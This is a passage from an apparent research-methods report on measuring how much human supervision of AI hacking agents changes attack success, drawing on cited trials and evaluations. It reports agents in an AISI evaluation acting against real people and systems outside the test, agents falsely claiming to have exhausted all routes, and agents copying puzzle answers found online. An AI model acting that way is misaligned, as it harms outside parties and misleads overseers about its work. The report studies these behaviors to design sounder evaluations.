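The largest body of data on goal-level direction comes from programmers. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with about 5 percent among people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

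Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise, from checking each action to watching for problems. That is plausible, but the figures have other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The product also required approval by default at the time, so some people were only changing that default to suit their preferences. Finally, the data cover only accounts opened after mid-September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was an unusually heavy user.

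Full takeover seems to be rare. In 7 percent of interruptions, users wanted to do the next step themselves, and in another 7 percent, they had received enough help to continue alone. If those shares hold for users at every level of experience, people take over in roughly one turn in a hundred.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions to see who made which decisions. A model read each session and divided the decisions in it into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it). On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions. Each prompt set off about 10 actions overall, about 8 when the person made most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made most of the planning decisions.

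Operators in a hacking trial would probably make fewer of the planning decisions than programmers, who decide what to build. Trial participants receive their objective from the researchers and may know nothing about the network. Programmers can also run tests to check an agent's work, and Anthropic warns that people may be slower to hand over control where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. In hacking, a successful step is often easy to confirm, because the agent either has access to the machine or doesn't. A failed step is harder to interpret, since the route may be closed or the agent may have tried it badly, and the operator then has to decide whether to step in.

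The data on experience are more useful here as a warning about training. Participants with four hours of practice resemble the newest users, who rarely interrupt the agent. Unless a trial also recruits people who have used agents for months, it will measure how beginners supervise an agent, even if its participants are experienced hackers.

### One novice and 29 competitors

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed a single novice who directed a hacking agent. She was an undergraduate and one of the paper's two authors, and had about six years of experience running computer systems but none in hacking competitions. After practicing with the agent on beginner puzzles, she attempted five challenges from an Austrian national competition. The comparison group was 29 survey respondents who had tried the competition's challenges the year before, though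 not all of them had tried all five.

| Challenge and difficulty | Competitors who tried it | Share who solved it | Their mean time | Novice with agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed, beginner | 18 | 89% | 1.8 hours | Solved in 7 hours |
| Cyber-Gateway, easy | 7 | 100% | 0.8 hours | Solved in 1 hour |
| Nokia, easy | 10 | 100% | 2.3 hours | Solved in 1 hour |
| KDF_Dream, medium | 4 | 25% | 3.3 hours | Unsolved after 10 hours |
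| 60-seconds-to-flag, hard | 4 | 50% | 7.7 hours | Solved in 4 hours |

She solved four of the five, and on each one she tried more strategies than the competitors' average. Her slowest success was on the easiest challenge, where the agent couldn't operate a tool it needed. She had to do that part by hand, which Schachner and Wachter say added to her time and number of attempts.

This single case shows that someone with her background can solve a hard challenge with an agent built on models that are now old. It also shows that a failing tool can force a person to take over when she isn't ready. It can't show how often either happens. Even if she had been chosen at random from a population of similar students, one success in one attempt would be compatible with a success rate anywhere from 2.5 to 100 percent.

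The comparison with the competitors is even weaker. They reported their own times from memory, and one competitor who took 18 hours on the hard challenge raised its average considerably. About seven in ten had used AI for penetration testing, so they were not a no-AI group. Schachner and Wachter sensibly ran no significance test, because one person is neither a sample nor an average.

### Does a novice help by stepping in?

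Whether a person improves an agent's attack seems to depend on her skill. The best evidence that people help comes from Yu and colleagues, whose participants all had practical penetration testing experience. Twelve of the 13 who reached the internal network with AI entered through the same application. One of them had first pointed the agent at a different application and moved it when progress stalled. The agent that ran without a human kept working on that different application and never got in.

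Even experienced participants made mistakes. One told the agent to try a route that two people without AI had used successfully. The route failed, and the agent got in another way. In another run, the agent corrected the participant's misreading of the network.

Evidence from competitions is also mixed. In the competition Xi and colleagues studied, teams that combined human and agent work solved an average of 7.7 of 16 challenges, against 5.5 for teams whose agents worked alone and 2.7 for teams that ran the tools themselves with AI advice. But only three teams combined the two, only two relied on agents alone, and all of them chose their own method. The combined teams did better at reverse engineering (44 percent against 0) and worse on web challenges (33 percent against 50). With so few teams, one more success or failure would change these percentages considerably.

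Most of the evidence suggests that novices gain little by stepping in. When the weakest teams in Tang and colleagues' competition got stuck, they often gave the assistant the whole challenge again without adding anything. This worked 13 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for novices' tasks overall. Novices also followed the assistant down dead ends because they couldn't recognize them. Those participants used a chatbot, but an operator who can't tell a dead end from slow progress will have the same difficulty with an agent.

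Coding shows a similar pattern. Among sessions that ran into trouble, Anthropic found clear evidence of eventual success in 4 percent of novices' sessions and 15 percent of experts'. Novices abandoned 19 percent of their troubled sessions, while everyone else abandoned 5 to 7 percent. Most of the overall gain in success came between novice and intermediate, so a modest amount of knowledge may be enough to make someone a useful operator. However, the model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and it rated expertise partly by whether the person corrected the agent or the reverse, so a session that went well could have made its user look more expert.

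A novice may not need to contribute much. When Sperisen and colleagues had an agent solve the challenges from the earlier RAND trial, their prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the only oversight they reported was minimal help with hung processes. If that is all an agent needs, a novice can provide it, and taking over could only hinder the agent.

The argument for letting novices step in is that some of the most valuable inputs require persistence more than skill. The participant who wouldn't accept that every route was exhausted rescued the attack by asking the agent to look further. A novice could do the same, and might be more willing to, since she wouldn't have an expert's reasons for thinking the situation hopeless. But she can also give up too early, which an agent running alone until its deadline is less likely to do.

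The two sides disagree partly because they consider different kinds of human input. The evidence of benefit is mostly about redirecting the AI, while the evidence of harm is mostly about giving up or repeating a request. There is hardly any evidence on takeover by novices, apart from the one student's seven-hour challenge. Simple redirections probably help people at every skill level, while takeover probably helps only those who could do the step themselves.

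Researchers can test this without recruiting more people. Each time a participant takes over, they can copy the practice network and the agent's record at that moment, and let the agent continue alone in several copies while she works in the original. For takeover *i*, let *Y*ᵢ be 1 if her attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, and let *q*ᵢ be the share of the copies that succeed in the same remaining time. Over *n* participants, counting only the first takeover by each, the average effect is

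*τ* = (1/*n*) Σ (*Y*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)

A positive *τ* means that participants who took over did better than the agent would have done had it continued alone. Researchers can calculate it separately for novices and experienced people, and do the same for participants who quit.

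## Unsupervised autonomous runs

In an unsupervised run, the agent works from a fixed starting prompt until it meets a fixed stopping rule, with no operator input. Researchers set a budget in advance, which may limit time, money or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* tested nine models with ten attempts per task. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the correct flag, ran out of room for more text, or had used 2.5 million tokens.

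The stopping rule also has to cover agents that give up. Agents sometimes say they have tried everything when they haven't, as one did in Yu and colleagues' trial. A harness can automatically send a message asking the agent to look further whenever it stops without finishing. The run still counts as unsupervised because the message never varies and nobody decides when to send it. But the agent gets some of the help that a persistent person would give, so the protocol should include the message.

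### Whose performance improves?

Uplift is a change in what a person can achieve, so an agent that works alone seems to leave nobody to uplift. In the invented example used so far, 30 percent of unsupervised runs succeed, compared with 10 percent of novices without AI. The difference of 20 percentage points doesn't measure a change in any person's performance.

Researchers can handle unsupervised runs in two ways. In a *capability test*, they write the prompt, launch the agent themselves and count how many runs succeed, without making any claim about uplift. In a *launch trial*, randomly assigned participants install the agent, write the prompt, start the run and don't intervene. This measures uplift because what a person can achieve includes what she can get a machine to do. A novice who starts an agent before bed and finds the retrieved file in the morning has completed the attack chain,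 much as an attacker does by scheduling a job to run unattended.

A capability test is still useful in a supervision trial. If its starting prompt matches the one in the goal-level condition, the difference between the two success rates is the operator's contribution. Developers also need such tests for their safety thresholds. For example, a trial in which operators help the model couldn't show whether it meets OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can develop working attacks on many hardened systems without human intervention, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a high-level goal alone.

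The success rate in a launch trial depends on two things that a capability test leaves out:

*p*(L) = *s* × *q*

Here *p*(L) is the share of people who would succeed if the researchers assigned all of them to launch an agent, *s* is the share who would get it running, and *q* is the average success rate of the runs they would start. Suppose 80 percent of novices install and launch the agent, and their prompts work 25 percent of the time on average, slightly less often than the researchers' prompt. Then 20 percent of novices succeed. The uplift over no AI is 10 points, half the figure from the subtraction above.

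The two rates will converge as agents become easier to install and less sensitive to wording. Nobody has yet run a launch trial to measure how far they have converged. The closest evidence is the competition that Xi and colleagues studied, but the two teams that relied on agents alone chose to do so. Novices assigned at random might not have got an agent running at all.

The record for the novice trial differs between the two designs mainly in who prepares the run.

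| Entry | Capability test | Launch trial |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The same model and settings as in the other conditions | The same |
| Harness version | Command and file tools; classifier off; the same safety filters as elsewhere; automatic "continue" message and restart of stuck commands | The same, but the participant installs it |
| Permission settings | The agent needs no consent on the practice network; network controls block everything outside it | The same |
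| Starting prompt | The task description used in every condition, plus an instruction not to wait for replies | Whatever the participant writes after reading the task description |
| Operator instructions and training | None | Four hours, including practice in installing and launching an agent |
| What counts as one action | The same definition and size limit as in the other conditions | The same |
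| Allowed inputs | None | None after launch |
| Time and cost limits | Eight hours, and the same cap on paid model use as elsewhere | The same, with installation included in the eight hours |
| Stopping rule | The agent completes the last step or time runs out | The same |

### Counting runs and counting people

A capability test samples runs, which are easy to repeat many times. If a prompt works 30 percent of the time, an estimate of that rate from 100 independent runs has a standard error (its typical chance error) of 4.6 percentage points. With 1,000 runs, the standard error falls to 1.4 points.

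A launch trial samples people. All the runs that one participant launches share her prompt and her mistakes, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence about people in general. If *n* participants launch *k* runs each, the standard error of the average success rate satisfies

SE² = [*σ*² + (*p*(1 − *p*) − *σ*²)/*k*] / *n*

where *p* is the average success rate and *σ*² is the variance of participants' individual rates. Extra runs per person shrink only the part of the expression that is divided by *k*. Suppose half of the participants write prompts that work 50 percent of the time and the other half write prompts that work 10 percent of the time. The average is again 30 percent, and *σ*² is 0.04. Twenty participants with 50 runs each then give a standard error of 4.7 points, but a team that treated the 1,000 runs as independent would report 1.4. A hundred participants with one run each would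 do slightly better than the twenty, with a tenth of the runs.

In *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), 80 people, split equally between two versions of a game, each played 40 rounds defending a simulated network against an automated attacker. The study correctly reports its sample size as 40 participants per version, rather than 1,600 rounds.

A capability test looks more precise partly because its result applies to only one prompt, and a different wording might have done much better or worse. Researchers can measure how much wording matters by having several people write prompts in advance and dividing the runs among the prompts. They should also freeze the prompts before the scored runs begin, because a team that rewrites its prompt after each failure is supervising the agent between runs.

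### RAND's retest

The best-known evidence on nearly unsupervised hacking comes from RAND, which reused the challenges from its own trial to test newer agents. Sperisen and colleagues gave them to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and model use cost less than $20 in total. The prompts were simple and contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. The researchers intervened only to get around hung processes, commands that never finish and can leave an agent waiting.

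Sperisen and colleagues conclude that people without security expertise can now solve even the challenges that almost everyone in the trial failed, if they can install Claude Code. They acknowledge that some non-technical users may still find it daunting to install and run, but they expect this barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can help with installation.

That conclusion is about novices, but no novices took part in the retest. It tested the agent's capability, so applying the result to novices requires assumptions about *s* and *q*. The simple prompts make the assumption about *q* plausible, but a researcher who deliberately leaves out technical knowledge may still ask for the right thing in a way that a real beginner would not. The retest also shows only that the agent can solve each challenge, not how often it would.

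One model used progress that another model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a finding about security, because attackers' agents could likewise exploit systems that someone has broken into before and only partly repaired. In a trial it is also a flaw, because the later run was easier than the earlier one. Researchers should restore the target to its original state before every run.

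### Is restarting a stuck process supervision?

RAND's retest is hard to classify because a person helped the agent with hung processes. This help could count as maintenance, since restarting a command gives the agent no idea about how to attack. But someone had to notice that the command was stuck and not just slow, which the agent might not have worked out alone.

Minimal help can also have a large effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that a command hangs in 30 percent of runs and an unsupervised agent then waits until time runs out. If 90 percent of all runs would succeed with someone there to deal with the hangs, only 63 percent would succeed without that person. One keystroke in each run that hangs would therefore raise the success rate by 27 percentage points.

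A run can reasonably be called unsupervised if no one makes a decision during it. It still qualifies if the harness automatically stops any command that has produced no output for ten minutes, as long as the same rule applies in every run. If a person watching the screen decides that a command has hung and stops it, that interruption counts as operator input, even if the harness would have stopped the command at the same moment. By this standard, RAND's retest falls under goal-level direction, though it involved very little direction.

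The automatic rule will sometimes kill a slow but working command that a person might have left alone. That loss should count against the unsupervised condition because it results from having no one watching. If a run hangs in a way the harness can't fix, researchers should let it fail.

### What else changed

The retest and the trial look like a comparison between an agent and a chatbot, but they differ in much more than supervision.

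| | RAND's trial | RAND's retest |
|---|---|---|
| Models | o3, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Tools | Chatbots | Claude Code, which can run commands |
| Who used the AI | Recruited novices and technical users | RAND's researchers |
| Supervision | The person carried out every action | A simple prompt, then help with hung processes |
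| Starting point | Participants' own work | In at least one case, another model's progress |

Any of these could account for much of the change. Tools alone can have a large effect. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes tests in which the American consultancy Booz Allen found that an inexpensive harness closed the gap between models the firm had ranked as more and less dangerous. The firm concluded that the risk lies in the whole system, not in the model. If a harness can improve a weak model that much, it may explain part of the improvement people attribute to newer models or to removing the human.

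The people differed too. Aguirre and colleagues recruited participants who were new to the challenges. The researchers who ran the retest knew that every challenge had a solution, so they were unlikely to give up early, whatever they wrote in the prompt.

RAND could cheaply measure how much of the gain came from the newer models by running Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 in Claude Code, if Anthropic still makes them available. To isolate the effect of supervision, researchers would have to give new participants the 4.6 models and assign some to chat-only advice and others to an agent. Even then, the comparison would include the effect of the agent's tools.

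### Retries

An agent that fails can simply start again. If each run succeeds with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds is

*P*(*k*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An agent that succeeds in 30 percent of runs has an 83 percent chance (1 − 0.7^5) of succeeding at least once in five independent runs. The same agent can therefore seem to fail most of the time in one paper and look nearly reliable in another. Both figures are correct, but a reader who compares the 83 percent with the 40 percent of people who succeed in a single attempt under goal-level direction will badly misjudge what the operators contributed. A team that keeps running an agent until it succeeds can report a success for any agent whose success rate isn't zero.

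The number of runs therefore has to be in the protocol before the first one starts. AISI's practice is a reasonable model. For one of its ranges, it plots each model's average progress over ten runs, each limited to 100 million tokens, and labels any "best attempt" as such. AISI says its scores on separate puzzles are also averages, over five or ten runs.

Ten runs, however, are too few to calculate the effect of retries precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. At those two rates, the formula gives a chance of success within five runs of 29 percent and more than 99 percent, respectively.

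Retries are cheap for an attacker. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's estimates that one 100-million-token run on a cyber range costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make 71 with DeepSeek. If each DeepSeek run had a 3 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 88 percent. A trial should therefore say whether it gives every condition the same number of attempts, the same hours or the same money. Since participants in the novice trial have eight hours, the fairest rule is to let an unsupervised agent restart as often as it can within the same time limit and cost cap.

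Wiz Research and Irregular measured cost per success because they had in mind attackers who can try many systems, retry without consequence and need to succeed only occasionally. Against a defended network, a failed attempt may alert the security team and make later attempts less likely to succeed, in which case the measure overstates what retries can achieve.

Treating runs as independent also overstates the benefit of retries when runs share a cause of failure. If half of the participants in the launch trial have prompts that work 50 percent of the time and half have prompts that work 10 percent of the time, then with five runs each, 97 percent of the first group and 41 percent of the second succeed at least once. The overall success rate is 69 percent, whereas five independent runs at the average rate of 30 percent would give 83 percent. If some prompts always work and the rest never do,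 retries add nothing.

### Who picks the best run?

A captured flag shows that a run succeeded, but many real objectives have no such automatic check. If each run has a 30 percent chance of success, a novice who launches five may receive five reports claiming success, of which one or two are true. If she can't tell which and picks one at random, her chance of success is still 30 percent. Retries help only someone who can recognize success, and a beginner may lack that skill.

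In a launch trial, the participant should choose which run's result to submit, unless the task has an automatic check that an attacker would also have. If researchers pick the best run for her, they supply the skill of judging the results. She should not be able to read a failed run's log and improve the prompt, because the series of runs would then have an operator even though no single run did. The harness should instead restart the agent with the original prompt.

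### The hardest range

Until late 2026, there was a clear limit to what unsupervised agents could do against hard targets. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that those two OpenAI models solved AISI's Zero Energy range without human help in every run that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research and was meant to stay unsolved for a while. Unlike earlier AISI ranges, it had no deliberately planted route for the attacker to find, and its security controls were stronger.

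*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took the five hours given in the headline and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

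AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the figures don't describe what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a configuration error gave the agents more access at the start than AISI had intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold. The range had automated controls, but no security team was monitoring it and responding. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting with a foothold separately, which will show how much the error helped. AISI also says that more time, more tokens or a different prompt might have changed the outcome where GPT-5.6 Sol failed.

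### What saturation does to the comparison

A task is saturated when nearly every attempt succeeds. If *p*(U) is the success rate of unsupervised runs and *p*(A) the rate in a supervised condition, then

*p*(A) − *p*(U) ≤ 1 − *p*(U)

because no success rate can exceed 100 percent. When unsupervised runs succeed 95 percent of the time, an operator can add at most 5 points, however skilled she is. She can still subtract a great deal, by refusing good proposals or giving up early. A trial on a saturated task can therefore show that people get in an agent's way but has almost no chance of showing that they help. A team that finds no benefit from supervision there has learned about the task, not about supervision.

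Whether a task is saturated depends on the budget as well as the model. GPT-6.2 Astra always solved Zero Energy when it had as long as it needed. But its median time was nearly twice an eight-hour session, so at most half of its runs would have finished in one. In a trial with an eight-hour limit, an operator who spotted a shortcut could raise the success rate considerably. When completion rates no longer distinguish the conditions, researchers can instead compare how long each condition takes or how much it costs.

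Harder tasks are the other remedy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on challenges with no planted weakness, the model solved 63 percent of those rated easy, 30 percent of the medium, 39 percent of the hard and none of the "Elite". The easy, medium and hard groups leave room for an operator to help or hinder. The Elite group is informative only if people can do something there that the agent can't, since otherwise every condition will score zero. The model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a task will be for an agent. A team should pilot candidate tasks with unsupervised runs before choosing among them.

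Choosing tasks on which unsupervised agents succeed about half the time limits how widely the results apply. These are the tasks where a person has the most room to help or hinder, so the results provide little information about tasks that are trivial or impossible for agents. Publishing the unsupervised success rate for each task lets readers see how hard it is for agents working alone.

Pilots also go out of date, because a trial can last for months and a range that looks hard when recruitment starts may be easy for the models on sale when it ends. A team can avoid this by using the same model throughout, but its results will then describe an old model. Sperisen and colleagues think that tests on passive targets are nearly exhausted and that evaluations now need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They admit that such tests cost far more and depend on how good the defenders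 are. In a supervision trial, the defenders would have to be equally good in every condition and unaware of which one they were facing.

### Watching without operating

Unsupervised runs still need monitoring, even though no one may steer them. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber evaluation in July 2026 in which agents took actions against real people and organizations outside the test in 10 of 122 runs. AISI found no resulting harm. It had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the first alert, but some of the behavior had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran. It is now introducing real-time monitoring and tighter network controls. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reported incidents with their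 agents.

In a supervision trial, it is difficult to keep the safety observer from becoming an operator. Her only control should be one that ends the run. If she can also send messages, she will be tempted to write "stay on the practice network", which would prevent a violation but also redirect the agent to its task. Written rules should allow her to stop the run only for safety reasons, such as an attempt by the agent to reach a real system or disable the monitoring. She should not stop it because the agent is wasting time, repeating itself or about to ruin its own attack.

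The observer should have no stake in the result and should apply the same rules in every condition, including those with an operator. Otherwise, only the unsupervised agent could be stopped. In the other conditions, she must not tell participants what she has noticed.

Automatic controls can steer an agent too. If software blocks an action and returns an error, the error shows that the route is closed, and the agent tries another, perhaps the correct one. This does not distort the comparison if the controls are identical in all conditions, because they are then part of the network. A filter that researchers switch on only for unsupervised runs would be a form of supervision.

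In some runs of AISI's evaluation, a mistake in the prompt implied that no solution existed within the rules, and AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push agents toward transgressive solutions. An observer who notices such a mistake shouldn't correct it during a run, since that would be operator input. The researchers should stop the affected runs, fix the prompt and restart. AISI is adding a check that the task can be solved by the intended route, which would catch most of these errors beforehand.

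### Scoring a stopped run

The way a trial counts runs stopped by the observer can change its success rate. Suppose that out of 100 unsupervised runs, 60 succeed, 30 fail and the observer stops 10. The success rate is 60 percent if the stopped runs count as failures, 67 percent if they are left out, and 70 percent if they count as successes.

Excluding stopped runs is the least defensible choice if the agent's own behavior caused the stop. Agents may be more likely to break the rules when the permitted routes aren't working, so many of the stopped runs were probably heading for failure, and excluding them would inflate the agent's success rate. The main analysis should count them as failures, because success means completing the task within its limits. But a criminal would not stop an agent for leaving a practice network, so this score may understate what the agent could do for a criminal.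 Reporting the range from 60 to 70 percent addresses that objection without requiring a guess about how the stopped runs would have ended.

Completed runs can also need a ruling on whether they count as solves. NIST reviewed transcripts from a set of 40 published puzzles and found three cases in which GPT-5 had got the answer or a walkthrough online, and one in which o3 had. The flag was correct each time, but the agent hadn't solved the puzzle as intended. The protocol should set the rule for such cases in advance, and the person who applies it shouldn't know which condition the run came from.

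An infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy, and AISI based its result on the 11 runs that finished. Excluding a run is reasonable if the fault that stopped it was unrelated to the agent. Counting this one as a failure would have lowered the success rate from 100 to 92 percent.

A safety stop can also cut off runs in which the agent broke no rules, as happened when AISI shut down its whole evaluation. Repeating only the interrupted runs would be a mistake, because an agent that had made no progress in seven of its eight hours would get another eight, while one that had already failed would not. If the trial launches runs in batches, the researchers can repeat the whole batch, including the finished runs, and score only the repeats. Any run in which the agent broke the rules should keep its original score.

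## When participants do not keep to their assigned level

Researchers can assign a supervision level, but they can't make participants keep to it. A novice in the per-action approval group may approve everything without reading, and one in the chat-only group may install an agent because the chatbot is too slow. The group's success rate then reflects a mixture of supervision levels. Medical trials have the same problem when patients don't take their pills, but counting pills is easier than measuring how closely someone reads an action before approving it.

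### Typical departures

Participants tend to depart from each condition in a different way, so each condition needs its own criterion for adherence. The thresholds below are somewhat arbitrary. Researchers should fix them before the trial, because otherwise they could adjust the thresholds until the result looked right.

| Assigned level | Typical departure | Criterion for adherence |
|---|---|---|
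| Chat-only advice | The participant installs an agent | She typed or pasted every command that ran, and her computer contacted no AI except the assigned chatbot |
| Per-action approval | She approves requests without reading them | She refused at least three of six planted flawed proposals |
| Goal-level direction | She never looks at the agent's work | She scrolled through the live log or sent an input in at least three-quarters of the hours the agent ran |
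| Unsupervised run (launch trial) | She steps back in after launch | The harness received no input from her after launch |

Software can prevent some of these departures. A locked-down computer can stop a participant from installing an agent, and a harness can ignore any messages the participant sends after launch. But no setting can make participants read what they approve. Most departures are probably toward less supervision, as when teams in Tang and colleagues' competition handed over more of the work to AI as the event went on.

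A participant assigned to goal-level direction who never looks at the agent's work hasn't broken any rule, since the condition allows her to leave the agent alone. Her result belongs in the main comparison. The criterion is for separately estimating how directing an agent affects people who actually direct it. The six labels that Yu and colleagues used for operator inputs (approve, steer, check, correct, inform and constrain) can help identify those people. If nearly all of a participant's inputs are approvals, she did little directing.

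### Activity is not attention

Clicks, messages and hours at the screen are easy to log, but they are poor measures of supervision. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed defects that made the automatic checks fail. When defects passed those checks, participants often missed them while feeling highly confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread evidence of the problem. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one said that even a long exchange could be mindless if it consisted mostly of "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever hadn't worked.

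By this standard, the table's criterion for goal-level direction is weak, because it shows only that the participant had the agent's work in front of her. Asking her afterward wouldn't help much. Participants in Yan's experiment reported feeling in control under all three permission systems, although one system let through considerably more unwanted actions than the others.

Planted flaws are better evidence because a participant can catch them only by reading the proposal. Like the defects that passed the checks, they must not trigger an error message, because that would alert even a participant who was not reading.

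### Porous conditions and changing models

People who run uplift studies don't expect to keep their conditions fully separate. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, the revised account of their 16 interviews, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) distinguish contamination, in which the control group gets hold of AI, from spillover, in which AI's effects spread indirectly as participants talk or share strategies. One interviewee expected much more cheating than in a drug trial, where patients who don't receive the drug probably can't get it elsewhere. In a supervision trial, the groups that use AI can also influence each other. For example, a participant who has spent a day approving the AI's actions may hear that people in the other group don't have to.

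The practitioners suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites, and separate sessions for each group. Some also proposed an amnesty after the study, when participants could admit breaking the rules without penalty. Paskov and colleagues note that paying people for good results imitates an attacker's motivation but also gives the control group a reason to cheat. Researchers could reduce that temptation by paying a second bonus for following the protocol, whatever the result.

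Models can also change during a trial. An interviewee who was designing a cybersecurity study noticed that public chatbots could run code and install programming tools in their own environments. If a chatbot gains that ability halfway through a trial, its users move some way toward having an agent without breaking any rule. Paskov and colleagues point out that short laboratory tasks are less exposed to updates than studies lasting months. But even when each session lasts only eight hours, recruitment takes much longer, and Aguirre and colleagues ran theirs from September to January. A team can reduce the problem by randomizing within each week, so that an update affects all the groups in roughly equal proportion.

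*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, acknowledges that evaluators usually can't prevent every form of non-adherence and asks them to report what they did about it. A supervision trial should also publish the share of participants in each group who met that group's criterion, because this number is needed for the analysis.

### Analysis by assignment

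Suppose, with invented figures, that 55 percent of people succeed under goal-level direction and 35 percent succeed if they really review every action. Half of the approval group, however, clicks through, and let us assume for now that clicking through gives the same results as goal-level direction. The approval group's success rate is then

0.5 × 35 + 0.5 × 55 = 45 percent

and the gap between the groups is 10 points instead of 20. Comparing everyone by the condition they were assigned to, whatever they did in it, is called analysis by assignment or intention-to-treat analysis. It preserves the benefit of randomization, and it answers a practical question: what would happen if a harness required approval, given how people respond to such requirements? It doesn't reveal what careful approval does.

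Dropping the people who clicked through requests without reading them and comparing the remaining half with the goal-level group works only if people who read requests would otherwise have done as well as people who don't. The columns of the next table differ only in how able the readers were to begin with. In each column, real approval lowers the readers' success by 20 points.

| Success rate | Readers equally able | Readers more able | Readers less able |
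|---|---|---|---|
| Readers, if under goal-level direction | 55% | 65% | 45% |
| Readers, with real approval | 35% | 45% | 25% |
| People who click through, in either group | 55% | 45% | 65% |
| Whole goal-level group | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Whole approval group | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Gap by assignment | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| Gap with readers only | 20 points | 10 points | 30 points |

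The comparison is flawed because researchers can identify the participants in the approval group who read their requests, but not the participants in the goal-level group who would have done so, since that group received no requests. Removing participants who admit to breaking the rules during an amnesty has the same flaw. It is better to keep everyone in the data and use the confessions to measure adherence.

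### The adherer estimate

Economists and medical statisticians have a way around this, called an instrumental-variable estimate. It uses the random assignment itself to work out the effect on people who adhere:

effect of real approval = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (*r*₁ − *r*₀)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the success rates of everyone assigned to approval and everyone assigned to goal-level direction, and *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the shares of those two groups that actually reviewed each action. In the example, the estimate is (45 − 55) / (0.5 − 0), or −20 points. If being assigned to approval doesn't change the success rate of the people who click through, the whole 10-point gap must come from the other half, so the gap within that half must be twice as large. The formula gives the right answer in all three columns of the table.

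It depends on several assumptions besides random assignment and a consistent definition of each condition:

- Assigning people to approval makes more of them review each action.
- Nobody does the reverse of what she is told, for example by reviewing every action only when the harness doesn't require it.
- One participant's assignment doesn't affect another's result.
- Assignment affects success only by making people really review actions.

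Some participants under goal-level direction may tell the agent to check with them before each step. If 10 percent do so and review what it sends, the divisor falls to 0.4, and a 10-point gap implies an effect of 25 points. The estimate also applies only to people who review actions because the harness requires it. These data can't show how the others would perform if someone forced them to read the actions.

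### When clicking through still costs time

The last assumption is the most likely to fail. Requiring approval slows the agent even if the participant clicks "yes" to everything, so assigning her to that level can cause her to fail even if she reviews nothing.

Suppose the waiting reduces success among people who click through from 55 to 49 percent. The approval group's rate is now 0.5 × 35 + 0.5 × 49, or 42 percent, and the gap is 13 points. Dividing by 0.5 gives 26, when the true effect is still 20. In general, if *c* is the share who really review, *τ* the points they lose by it, and *δ* the points that the others lose by clicking, and if nobody in the goal-level group reviews every action, the formula gives a loss of

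*τ* + *δ*(1 − *c*) / *c*

If half the group adheres, the error equals *δ*. If a quarter adheres, the error is three times *δ*, and the estimated loss in this example would be 38 points. The correction is therefore least reliable when adherence is low, which is when a trial most needs it. The error can also be in the opposite direction if having to click keeps people at the keyboard and they notice that the agent is stuck.

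Researchers can measure *δ* by adding a delay-only group, whose agent pauses before each action for about as long as a quick click takes, then goes ahead without asking. The difference between this group and ordinary goal-level direction estimates how much waiting hurts performance, but excludes any benefit of being at the keyboard. A team that can't add this group should report the adherer estimate for several plausible values of *δ* and treat the gap by assignment as its main result.

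The criterion for adherence also affects the estimated effect. Suppose that half of the participants catch 60 percent of flawed proposals and the other half catch 14 percent. If adherence means refusing at least three of six planted flaws, 82 percent of the attentive half and 4 percent of the inattentive half will pass. Measured adherence is then 43 percent, and dividing a 10-point gap by it gives an estimate of 23 points. If two refusals are enough, measured adherence rises to 58 percent and the estimate falls to 17 points. The true effect is 20 points in both cases. A team should publish the estimate under at least one stricter and one looser criterion than its own.

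### How many participants

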